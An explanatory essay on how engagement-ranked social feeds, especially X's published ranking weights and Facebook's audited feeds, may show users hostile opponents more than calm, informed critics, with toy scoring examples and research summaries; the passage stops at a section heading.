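# Why social feeds show hostile opponents and rarely calm, informed critics

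## How a ranked feed works, and what "bubble" and "anti-bubble" mean

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) show each user posts in a feed, a scrolling list. There are far more posts than anybody could read, so software decides the order, and on most large platforms it does so mainly by predicting which posts the user will react to. Since about 2011, critics have worried that such feeds hide political opponents from one another. A newer complaint is nearly the opposite, that people meet their opponents online all the time, but mostly the rude and ill-informed ones, and seldom someone who disagrees calmly and knows the subject. Researchers have tested both complaints and disagree about how much of the problem the software causes.

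### From millions of posts to the top of the screen

Computer scientists call this software a recommender system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that researchers know a good deal about how such systems work, despite their reputation as black boxes. X's system is unusually easy to inspect because its engineers published the code behind its main feed, For You, on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported.

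ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* sets out the steps X follows when a user opens the For You feed. The system first loads the accounts the user follows and the posts they recently liked, replied to or reposted. Next it gathers posts that might appear, both from the accounts the user follows and from a search through everybody else's posts, according to *x algorithm*, the documentation from xAI, the AI company whose engineers build the system. Another guide to the code, also titled *x algorithm*, explains that this search cuts millions of posts to thousands. A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or click on each remaining post. The system combines these estimates into one score, giving some reactions more weight than others, and sorts the posts by score.

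The user makes the last cut when they stop scrolling. If 2,000 candidate posts reach the sorting stage and the user reads 20, the other 99% go unseen. The model also scores each post independently of the others, so its predictions don't account for whether the top posts together give a fair picture of anyone.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "engagement-based ranking" for systems like this, which order posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share, watch or linger on them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including staying on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok's predicted watching time, likes and comments, according to press reports from 2021. The computer scientist Narayanan examined the code that Twitter released in March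 2023 and found an engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use (*Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, 2023).

The 2026 code does the same job differently. xAI reports that it removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb, leaving a model to learn relevance from users' past behaviour. Insults could therefore rise in the feed just because users replied to them, even if nobody at X wrote a rule favouring insults.

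Platforms have a commercial reason to rank this way, because they sell users' attention to advertisers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes companies tuning their feeds for longer sessions, more reactions and more return visits. This seems to work. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which users stayed on the platform longer with the ranked feed than with an unranked one.

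The unranked alternative, the chronological feed, shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Researchers who audit feeds usually use it as their baseline, and they say ranking "amplifies" a kind of post when the ranked feed contains more of it than the chronological feed does. This comparison accounts for whom the user chose to follow. But a chronological feed isn't a neutral sample of opinion, because opponents appear in it only if the user follows them or follows someone who shares their words, perhaps to mock them. A ranked feed also searches accounts the user doesn't follow, so opponents can appear that way too.

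### Sides, dislike and a unit of size

Political psychologists call a person's own side the in-group and the opposing side the out-group. For a Labour voter in Britain, Labour supporters are the in-group and Conservative supporters the out-group.

Affective polarisation means dislike of the opposing side, rather than disagreement with its policies. Surveys often measure it on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 shows a gap of 60 degrees, even if the two parties' tax plans are nearly identical.

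Researchers compare results from different scales by converting them to standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how far values typically fall from their average. If ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 degrees, a new feed that raises them by 4 degrees has an effect of 0.2 SD, which by convention counts as small.

Small differences in score can still matter when software picks from the top of a long list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking scores follow a bell curve and that 1 in 100 calm posts scores high enough for the user to see it. If hostile posts score half a standard deviation higher on average, about 3.4 in 100 of them will score high enough. So if a tenth of the candidate posts by opponents are hostile, about 27 per cent of the opponents' posts the user sees will be hostile. If hostile posts score a full standard deviation higher, that share rises to about half.

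### Bubble and anti-bubble

The writer Eli Pariser coined the phrase "filter bubble" in 2011 for the possibility that personalised ranking narrows the range of content and opinion a user sees. *Filter bubbles* (2025), from the research programme AlgoSoc, still defines it similarly. Dubois and Renna, in *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment*, distinguish it from the echo chamber, which people make for themselves by choosing agreeable sources. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned of echo chambers in 2001. The difference matters less when the question is what appears on the screen, so "bubble" can mean any feed that leaves out the other side, whether software or the user excluded it.

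An anti-bubble is a feed that shows the other side, but mostly those members who are hostile and argue weakly. The term is only descriptive, and people make the same complaint without using it. In *You're Not in a Bubble, That's Whay You're So Mad*, the blogger Birchler rejects the filter-bubble story, arguing that "we are seeing so much from the other side" that it drives people insane. Birchler describes Twitter's culture as one of "dunking" on people one thinks are wrong, for an audience that already agrees. Birchler gets on well with many people who hold different views on politics or religion, but finds such relationships much rarer with people known only online.

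That is one person's impression, but scholars have reached similar conclusions in other ways. Dubois and Renna cite research on Twitter conversations about the Catalan independence referendum, in which people engaged with the other side and the exchanges were confrontational. In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, the media scholar Bruns (2026) argues that hyperpartisan communities grow out of too much connection, and that people searching for information cocoons have been addressing the wrong problem.

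Sorting posts by who wrote them and in what tone gives four cells, and the two complaints make different predictions about them.

| | Calm | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Ally** | Bubble: present. Anti-bubble: present. | Bubble: present. Anti-bubble: present. |
| **Opponent** | Bubble: empty. Anti-bubble: empty. | Bubble: empty. Anti-bubble: full. |

A bubble hides all opponents, while an anti-bubble shows the hostile ones and hides only the calm ones. A study that counts how many posts come from the other side can therefore rule out a bubble, but it can't distinguish an anti-bubble from a healthy mixture because it doesn't measure tone.

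Real feeds will not have perfectly empty cells, and tone is only part of what matters, since a post of any tone can be ignorant or well argued. The newer complaint is, more exactly, that feeds lack calm critics, meaning opponents who are civil, informed and argue the strongest version of their case. It also matters what a feed is compared with, because hostile posts might dominate either because ranking favours them or because the opponents who post are angrier than those who stay silent. The user gets a distorted idea of the opposing public either way, but changing the ranking would do much less to fix the second problem.

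### Straw man, weak man, steel man

Suppose a town plans to replace the parking on its shopping street with a cycle lane. Most objectors worry about deliveries and customers who cannot walk far.

A supporter of the lane who claims that the objectors want to ban bicycles has built a straw man, a position that nobody in the dispute holds. But suppose one objector really did post that cyclists who get knocked down have it coming. A supporter who shares a screenshot of that post, commenting that this is who opposes the lane, is using a weak man, a poor argument that some opponent really makes, presented as if it represented the whole side. The Slate Star Codex essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) makes the same distinction. Its example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, a real congregation that pickets funerals and that hardly any believer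 would accept as typical.

A steel man is the strongest version of an opposing case, built by someone who does not hold it. Here the supporter might work out that a lane one street over would serve cyclists equally well and spare the shops. Word Spy's *steel man* traces the term to 2003 and quotes a 2011 definition from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. The idea is much older. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, as quoted by the free-speech organisation FIRE, wrote that where important truths lack opponents "it is indispensable to imagine them".

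In *On Liberty* (1859), however, Mill preferred that people hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" rather than imagine them. The pharmacist on the shopping street who stands up with a count of her weekly deliveries is a calm critic, and she may raise a difficulty that no supporter would have thought of. The philosophers Aikin and Casey add in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) that improving an opponent's argument can also misrepresent a debate, which they call an "iron man". Their example is a blogger who defended a politician's false denial by substituting a more defensible claim, which made the interviewer who had caught the error look ill-informed.

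Philosophers developed the idea of the "weak man" by widening the older idea of the straw man. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin proposed in 2006 that one can misrepresent a whole debate by choosing a weak opponent to answer, as *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) recounts. *Don't Feed The Trolls* divides the move into three steps: picking the weakest argument that opponents actually make, defeating it, and drawing a larger conclusion about their case or their competence. Only the last step is a mistake. Two friends can harmlessly laugh at a silly blog post if they remember that better arguments exist. On a feed, someone who shares a screenshot of a post may state the larger conclusion, but when ranking software shows the post, readers draw that conclusion themselves.

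The rarer the example, the more misleading it is. *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who distinguishes criticising a viewpoint for a foolish position that no adherent holds from criticising it for one that some adherents hold. But "some" could mean a few or most. The screenshot is misleading if one objector in 500 wishes cyclists harm, but fair if half of them do. The complaint about anti-bubbles therefore depends on how common such views are among opponents, as well as on what feeds show.

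### Why a true example can mislead more than a false one

Checking can expose a false report, but the screenshot is genuine. The objector wrote the post, and nobody has altered it. It misleads readers about how common such posts are among objectors, which they can't learn from any single post. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, observe that people can detect a misrepresentation of opponents only if they know what the correct representation is. A resident who has talked to forty objectors has that knowledge, but one who knows them only through a feed does not, and won't get it by reading more of the same feed.

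The LessWrong essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* imagines a world of Blue and Green partisans who report the rolls of a die. Blue, green and grey come up equally often, so an honest reporter's results are about a third of each. Ordinary citizens of a Green city find those reports unthinkably Blue. If the parallel holds, a user who has seen mainly furious objectors may mistake an accurate account of objectors for a whitewash.

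Slate Star Codex describes the mental change as an attempt to "re-center a category". Most people think of a sparrow as a typical bird and an ostrich as an odd one, but on a planet of ostriches and emus, a sparrow would look bizarre. Someone whose typical objector is the man in the screenshot will likewise see the pharmacist as an exception, so she will spend her first minutes at the microphone explaining that she wishes cyclists no harm. The essay also describes an inoculation effect, in which people who have seen a bad argument refuted become harder to persuade with a better argument for the same conclusion. It presents both effects as plausible but doesn't measure either.

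Meeting mostly poor critics can also make people more sure of their own views. In *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, the blogger Masley describes people who adopt an extreme idea, meet many critics, find almost all of them misinformed and unkind, and conclude that the idea is probably right. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the post says this inference fails because most critics of any idea argue badly, whether the idea is true or false. If 95% of critics would argue badly in either case, meeting one who does should not change one's confidence in the idea. An informed critic is a better test, since a false idea should fare worse against one than a true idea would.

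### Four views of what feeds do

Some still hold that feeds hide opponents, and the University of Rochester's February 2026 article *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* presents new research that starts from this view. Others think users do meet opponents, but that engagement-based ranking selects the worst of them because hostility draws reactions. Others attribute the selection to people, who seek out, share and mock the worst opponents with or without an algorithm. Some researchers doubt that the contents of a feed matter as much as these views suppose, because changing them seems to have little effect on political attitudes.

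## The view that feeds hide the other side

According to a New Statesman interview, Pariser began to worry when Facebook showed him updates only from friends who shared his politics, while Twitter, which did little personalising at the time, still showed him both conservatives and liberals. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser calls the software responsible "prediction engines".

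People chose agreeable newspapers and channels long before personalised feeds existed, but Pariser thinks personalised filters are worse. A Fox News viewer has picked a conservative channel, can allow for its slant and shares it with other viewers. People with a personalised feed can easily mistake it for an unbiased picture, because they didn't choose the filter, can't see it and no one else gets the same one.

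### Why like-minded company might matter

Before feeds took their present form, Sunstein worried about readers choosing their own news. *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* starts from technology specialist Nicholas Negroponte's 1995 prediction that people would soon read "the Daily Me", a newspaper each reader designs. Sunstein thinks democracy also needs unplanned encounters. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* (2009), he values city parks and pavements because people come across ideas there that they didn't ask for and may dislike, and he thinks general-interest newspapers and broadcasters did a similar job in the twentieth century.

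Sunstein sees group polarisation as the danger of losing these encounters. *Fragmentation and Cybercascades* defines it as the tendency of people who deliberate together to move towards a more extreme version of what they already thought. In a talk about the book *#Republic*, Sunstein (2017) described an experiment in two Colorado cities, left-leaning Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The researchers put residents into groups of five or six with others from the same city. Each person gave a private opinion on climate change, same-sex unions and affirmative action, discussed the issues until the group reached a verdict, and then gave a private opinion again. In both cities people became more unified, more confident and more extreme.

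Sunstein gives three reasons. Most of the arguments people heard favoured the side most of them already took. Tentative people grew surer once somebody agreed with them. Doubters kept their doubts to themselves to protect their reputations, and some then found it embarrassing to contradict, even anonymously, what they had just said aloud.

American appeals courts provide a test outside the laboratory because they randomly assign judges to panels of three. Sunstein reports that in ideologically contested cases, Republican appointees cast liberal votes about 38% of the time and Democratic appointees about 51%, a gap of 13 points. The gap often grows to between 30 and 40 points when each judge sits with two colleagues from the same party. Judges don't choose their panels, so a preference for like-minded colleagues can't explain the wider gap.

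These are good reasons to think like-minded company makes people more extreme, but neither case involves a feed. The Colorado groups talked face to face, where silence is noticeable and disagreement takes courage. Someone scrolling alone feels less of that pressure, though they may scroll every day for years.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen (2020) argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that Sunstein and Pariser mostly describe people who haven't heard the other side and neglect those who have heard it but don't believe it.

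Nguyen uses the term "epistemic bubble" for a network whose members haven't heard the other side because it leaves out relevant voices. Software can cause the omission, but so can friendship or a move to a like-minded neighbourhood. Every source in the network may be reliable. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent professors of aesthetics, who hears about every new opera but misses the country's slide into fascism. Bubbles also make their members overconfident. Someone who chooses advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet learns almost nothing from their agreement about it.

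Nguyen defines an echo chamber more narrowly than Dubois and Renna, who use the term for agreeable company that people choose for themselves. For Nguyen, it is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. Members must also hold beliefs that justify this difference in trust. Nguyen's main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on conservative talk radio. The host Rush Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and, when he answered opposing views, also questioned the integrity of anyone who held them.

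The two conditions call for different remedies. People in an epistemic bubble have no particular reason to dismiss an outsider, so hearing the missing voices can burst the bubble. Members of an echo chamber have already learned why they should dismiss outsiders, so meeting one can make matters worse. Nguyen takes this explanation from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls the process "evidential preemption".

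In the cycle lane dispute, suppose an organiser warns the lane's supporters that shopkeepers will turn up with invented delivery figures. When the pharmacist presents an honest count of her deliveries, the supporters have already discounted it, and they think they have just seen the organiser's prediction come true. Say a supporter initially thought the organiser was 60% likely to be trustworthy. The supporter also expected such a prediction to come true 95% of the time if the organiser was trustworthy and 70% of the time if not. After the pharmacist speaks, the supporter should raise the 60% to about 67%.

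Pizzagate was a conspiracy theory about a child sex trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of the online forum that promoted it, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Forum members concluded that Welch was a paid actor.

Nguyen offers cases and an argument but doesn't estimate how many people live this way. If the argument is right, though, an echo chamber can survive even when its members' feeds are full of opponents. Hostile opponents might even help maintain it by confirming members' expectation that outsiders are vicious. Members would find a courteous outsider harder to dismiss.

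### What Facebook users saw

The best evidence that feeds underrepresent the other side comes from Facebook, whose researchers could see what users saw. Facebook (2015) studied people who stated their politics on their profiles and tracked "cross-cutting" news, meaning hard news that appeals to the other side. Such stories made up 29.5% of the hard news that users' friends shared, 28.9% of what users saw in their feeds and 24.9% of what they clicked on. Ranking therefore removed about one cross-cutting story in fifty, and users' clicks lowered the share further. Users' choice of friends had already limited what could reach them, since on average only 23% of their friends claimed an opposing ideology.

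*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election to compare all the political news that could have appeared in their feeds with what did appear after ranking, and then with what they engaged with. Ideological segregation was high to begin with and rose at each step. The study also found a substantial part of the news that only conservatives consumed, with no liberal equivalent. This part included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

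In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing (2023) explains that segregation is measured on an index from 0, when liberals and conservatives all visit the same outlet, to 1, when they have no outlet in common. Messing, who worked on the 2015 study while at Facebook, accepts that segregation is high but disputes that ranking increased it, because the result depends on whether one counts websites or individual stories. If a country's only news site ran two columns, one read only by liberals and the other only by conservatives, segregation would be 0 when counted by website but 1 when counted by story.

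In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), an exchange of letters in *Science*, Messing points out that segregation rises after ranking when González-Bailón and colleagues count websites, but shows no meaningful overall rise when they count stories. González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the overall figure combines opposite changes. Ranking increased segregation among stories posted by users and by pages (the public profiles of organisations and celebrities), but greatly reduced it among stories posted in Facebook groups. They add that the uniformly conservative cluster grew after ranking by either measure.

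Judging from these figures, I think Messing has the stronger argument about the average, because counting by website obscures the differences that the index should detect.

But an average near zero could still mean that ranking narrows the news for some users and broadens it for others. Neither side's figures include the effects of the software that recommends friends, pages and groups, which affects what could appear in a feed. Facebook has since begun adding posts from accounts that users don't follow.

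In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) looked at everything in the feed, including holiday photos. They used a Facebook model that scores each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. Over three months in the summer of 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of the posts they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from those on the other side.

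However, few users were cut off from other views. About a fifth (20.6%) got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, while slightly more (23.1%) got less than a quarter from them. Political posts were somewhat more one-sided, with 29% of users getting more than three quarters of these posts from like-minded sources.

Political posts also made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. If cross-cutting sources supplied the same share of political posts as of all posts, about one in every hundred posts a typical user saw was a political post from the other side.

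These figures classify posts by who shared them, not by whose views they contain. A conservative cousin's wedding photos count as cross-cutting for a liberal user. When a liberal friend shares a screenshot of a conservative's worst remark, the post counts as like-minded, even though it may be the only conservative opinion the user reads that day. Nyhan and colleagues also found in an experiment that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources reduced the uncivil language they saw, so some of the hostility in feeds evidently comes through allies.

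### Few people rely on one feed

Someone with a one-sided Facebook feed can still encounter other views on the evening news, from a colleague who complains about taxes or in a newspaper that a relative left on the table. The sociologist Jacobs made this argument early on in reply to Sunstein, saying that in a mixed society hardly anyone can use technology to escape other points of view, except people who have already isolated themselves.

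Later research mostly supports Jacobs. Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*. They concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people assume, and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Dubois and Renna likewise conclude that very few people get caught in either, and criticise single-platform studies because people rarely rely on just one platform.

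Researchers still disagree partly because they measure different things. Those who study whether people connect with others like themselves often find echo chambers, while those who study everything people read and watch usually don't. Both groups can be right about the same person, whose friends may nearly all vote one way while the television news covers both parties.

Offline life doesn't obviously expose people to a better mix of views either. Sunstein's Colorado groups were like-minded because their cities were, without any algorithm sorting them. Nguyen cites work by Seth Flaxman and colleagues suggesting that social media increase people's exposure to news from across the political divide. Sunstein conceded part of this in 2017, when he told Harvard Law School that people are not necessarily more isolated from diverse views than before, but that many like to isolate themselves.

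Nguyen responds that studies of media diets count only against epistemic bubbles. James Nelson and James Webster, for instance, found that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time there. That is good evidence that people encounter the other side's sources, but not evidence of whether they trust what they read or go there to find something to mock.

Where people do separate, ranking may not be the cause. Farrell and Shalizi (2024), in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*, model an internet with search engines but no engagement-based ranking. Dissatisfied people arrive one at a time, looking for arguments that justify how they already feel. Each person joins an existing community with probability ρ, choosing among communities in proportion to their size, or else starts a new one. For large k, the share of communities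 with at least k members is roughly proportional to k to the power −1/ρ.

If ρ is two thirds, communities at least ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. If better search raises ρ to 0.9, they are about 13 times as rare, so more people end up in a few very large communities. If a million searchers are split into separate pools of 1,000, roughly as geography split people before the web, the giant communities can't form. The model makes it plausible that bubbles would exist without engagement-based ranking, but it can't show how much ranking adds to them.

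### Rarer opponents need not be ruder

The bubble view can explain why a user sees few opponents of any kind, but not why those who appear are so often hostile. Suppose 100 posts by opponents could reach a user, and 10 of them are hostile. A filter that removes 80 posts regardless of tone leaves 20, of which about 2 are hostile, so the proportion is still about a tenth. If half of the posts the user sees are hostile, either something favours hostile posts over calm ones or about half of the opponents' posts were hostile to begin with.

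Hostile posts could still do more damage when posts from the other side are rare. A user who sees one political post from the other side in every hundred posts has little to compare it with if that post is abusive. The loss of friends from the feed, which first alarmed Pariser, may matter particularly here, because a friend who votes the other way has more reason than a stranger to be polite.

Pariser told the New Statesman that on Facebook, a story about somebody surviving cancer gets plenty of likes, while it is harder to click "like" on the war in Libya. Software that predicted only likes might therefore fill a feed with good news and bland agreement. But platforms also predict replies, and people can reply to a post because they hate it.

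## The view that engagement ranking selects hostile opponents

Such angry replies are central to the view that ranking selects the worst opponents. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that X's model, trained on users' reactions, has learned that "anger keeps people on the platform". Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) criticizes X's ranking code on related grounds, in connection with the summer 2024 riots in Britain.

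### Adding up the predictions

The score that ranks each post is a sum of the model's predictions, each multiplied by a weight:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Reactions that suggest the user didn't want the post, such as muting or blocking its author, have negative weights. The platform chooses the weights, and Narayanan points out that Twitter stored them separately from its code because it needed to adjust them often. Adjusting the weights can therefore quickly change what a feed shows, even if the users, posts and code stay the same.

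An invented example has one user and three posts, by an ally, a hostile opponent and a calm critic. The user quite often likes the ally's posts but has little to add to them. They almost never like the hostile opponent's post, but have a 2% chance of replying to it. They occasionally like the calm critic's post and, more rarely, reply to it. A like is worth 1 throughout.

| Post by | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 1 | Score if a reply is worth 10 |
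|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.140 |
| Hostile opponent | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.201 |
| Calm critic | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.040 |

When a reply is worth 10 likes, the hostile opponent's post ranks first. When a reply is worth one like, the ally's post ranks first and both opponents' posts score about a fifth as much. The ally's score, 0.10 + 0.004r, equals the hostile opponent's, 0.001 + 0.02r, when the reply weight r is about 6.2. Changing only this weight can therefore turn a bubble into an anti-bubble, so Pariser's worry about a Facebook that ran on likes and the newer complaint about X could both be accurate.

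The calm critic's post never ranks first, however much weight replies get, because the ally's post is more likely to get both a like and a reply. The calm critic's post also ranks below the hostile opponent's once a reply counts for more than about 1.06 likes.

Real systems count more than two reactions, though, and a calm critic's post could rank higher if people read it slowly or send it to a friend. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, describes about sixty predictions. In that version, copying a post's link is worth 40 likes, and each second of viewing time is worth 0.008 of a like. With those weights, the calm post in the toy case would match the hostile one's score if the user were likely to spend 20 seconds longer on it, or were 0.4 percentage points more likely to copy its link. The walk-through warns that such calculations don't give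 real exchange rates, partly because the model may rescale its predictions, so the 20 seconds is a rough figure.

The hostile post would also lose its lead if the user were slightly more likely to tap "not interested" on it. Under the August weights, that tap subtracts about as much from a post's score as 86 likes add. An extra 7 in 10,000 chance of a tap would put the hostile post behind the ally's, and an extra chance of about 20 in 10,000 would put it behind the calm critic's too. The hostile post ranks first only because this user argues with posts that they could dismiss with a tap. Narayanan welcomed the heavy penalties in Twitter's 2023 formula because they let people improve their feeds by spending a little time on the negative buttons.

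### How one angry reply brings more

The formula has no term for tone, so "Thanks, I hadn't thought of that" and "you people are disgusting" both count as replies. Either one raises the model's estimate that this user will reply to similar posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which reports an audit of X by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, describes an algorithm that "mistakes outrage for interest".

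Suppose the model at first estimates only a 0.5% chance that the user in the toy case will reply to a hostile post. With a reply worth 10, such posts score 0.051, well below the ally's 0.14, and seldom appear. Then the user loses their temper one evening and answers several. If the estimate rises above 1.4%, hostile posts outrank the ally's and appear more often, so the user has more chances to reply. Even a user who isn't especially quarrelsome could keep hostile posts at the top, since answering one in 70 is enough.

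The loop can end. If the bad evening was an exception and the user goes back to answering one hostile post in 200, a good model will lower its estimate again as unanswered posts accumulate. The loop continues only if the user keeps answering often enough, perhaps because a feed full of provocation makes them more combative. So the claim that angry replies bring more of the same is partly a claim about people's tempers, which can't be tested by reading the code.

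Replies can also affect which posts get scored. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X searches for candidate posts using the user's recent interactions as well as a longer-term profile, so an argument today can change tomorrow's pool of posts. The effect can be abrupt. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), a blog post about using X's feeds, quotes someone who liked one penguin picture early in the year and reported that the feed instantly became "80% penguinposting". This is one person's estimate about a harmless topic, but the feed might react just as strongly to an argument.

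People also adjust what they post in response to ranking. *Twitter Thoughts For You* says that its writer has gone viral a few times, and that this always involved being at least a little toxic and leaving room for people to say the post was wrong. If many people notice the same thing, more posts will be provocative. A chronological feed would then contain more provocation too, so an audit comparing it with the ranked feed would miss that part of ranking's effect.

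### The weights that X has published

In 2023, Twitter's ratio of reply weight to like weight was far above the toy case's tipping point of 6.2. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, puts a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, another guide to the code, gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a ratio of 27. The difference may be because Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it, as Narayanan noted at the time.

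When a reply counts as much as 27 likes, the hostile opponent in the toy case scores 0.541 and the ally scores 0.208. The 2023 rules gave the equivalent of 150 likes for a reply that the post's author then answered, whether the exchange was friendly or insulting.

The August 2026 code is less lopsided. Social Media Today lists its main weights, taken from an analysis by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) gives the older penalties. The two sets are easier to compare when expressed as numbers of likes.

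| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 (in likes) | X, August 2026 (in likes) |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 2 | 2 |
| Reply | 27 | 10 |
| "Not interested" | −148 | −86 |
| Mute | not separate | −118 |
| Block | not separate | −62 |
| Report | −738 | −468 |

The weights in this table multiply predicted chances, so a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the score at all. The table therefore isn't a list of what X values. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the software subtracts points according to the chance that a particular viewer will report the post, and doesn't count reports that other people have already made, so the rumour that a single report cancels 468 likes is wrong.

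Replies are rare, but they can still supply much of a post's ranking score because each one counts for more than a like. Replies made up 6.8% of users' interactions in the audit by Epstein and colleagues, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If all the other interactions had been likes, and the model's predictions matched those frequencies, replies would supply about 42% of the points at a weight of 10 likes and about 66% at a weight of 27.

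The toy case rests on an untested assumption that the model predicts ten times as many replies to a hostile post as to a calm one. In 2023 Twitter released neither its trained models nor its users' data, and Narayanan concluded that nobody outside the company could tell why the system amplified one kind of content over another. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that the August 2026 release let outsiders run the ranker themselves. Somebody could now test the assumption by running a hostile post and a calm one on the same subject through the ranker for the same reader.

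### What X changed in 2026

The strongest support for this view comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. On 18 August 2026, Bier responded to press coverage of Epstein's audit by writing that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", 404 Media reported. Ragebait is material that provokes people into reacting, and the reply predictor is the model's estimate of whether a user will reply. Bier added that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. In July, X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

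X had described the July change differently at the time. On 13 July, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported it as a way to show people more from mutuals, meaning accounts that follow each other. Bier said then that the algorithm had been missing data about mutuals, so friends appeared less in people's replies and the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (quoted in *Twitter Thoughts For You*).

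*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X added 15 points to the ordinary reply weight of 5, so the code makes a reply worth four times as much as before, not fifteen times. The bonus applies only to original posts by mutuals. X also multiplies a post's whole score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author.

Under these rules, the ally in the toy case outranks the hostile opponent if the ally is a mutual and the opponent is a stranger. The ally's score rises from 0.14 to 0.26, while the hostile opponent's falls to 0.15. A calm critic who is a mutual rises from 0.04 to 0.10 but still ranks below the hostile stranger. If the hostile opponent is a mutual, such as a brother-in-law who posts insults about the user's party, the score rises to 0.80, the highest of all. The change favours people the user knows, whatever their tone. Facebook's figures on users' friends suggested that most people's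 friends share their political leaning, so X may have reduced the anti-bubble partly by moving feeds back towards a bubble.

Boosting friends' posts can reduce ragebait without penalising it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says that a request to the feed returns 35 posts, so each extra post by a friend pushes out something else. But Bier gave no figures for the tenfold fall in ragebait and didn't say how X had measured it. *Twitter Thoughts For You* found that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 items in the For You feed after the change, up from 27% in April. Other accounts' share therefore fell from 73% to 63%, which is too little to cut ragebait tenfold unless nearly all of it was in the posts that disappeared. Some users quoted in the same post said that almost everything they now saw came from people they followed, so a much bigger fall in ragebait is plausible for them. Engadget's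 reporter saw no such improvement and described a feed full of trolls in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

Bier's explanation of the cause is more convincing than the claim about how well the fix worked. A company gains little by admitting that its own predictor spread ragebait, but it has an obvious reason to say the problem is nearly solved.

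X has kept adjusting the system since then. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* describes the early December release, which raised the value of a like from 0.5 points to 0.708. If an ordinary reply is still worth 5 points, it now equals about 7 likes, only just above the tipping point in the toy case.

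The same release addresses provocation more directly through a spam check that labels posts that seem to push people to reply. X says its ranking then ignores the predicted replies to those posts. Mick also reports that posts labelled as insulting people never appear in the For You feeds of users who don't follow the author. Mick thinks the reply rule is probably active but can't confirm it, because its final switch isn't in the public code.

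If it is active and the label catches the hostile post in the toy case, that post's score falls from 0.201 to 0.001 and the calm critic moves up to second place. The result depends heavily on which posts the label catches. A post with the question "who else is sick of these people?" is plainly meant to draw replies, but a sneer that doesn't invite replies may draw just as many.

### Facebook's 2018 change, and how extreme users can lead moderate ones

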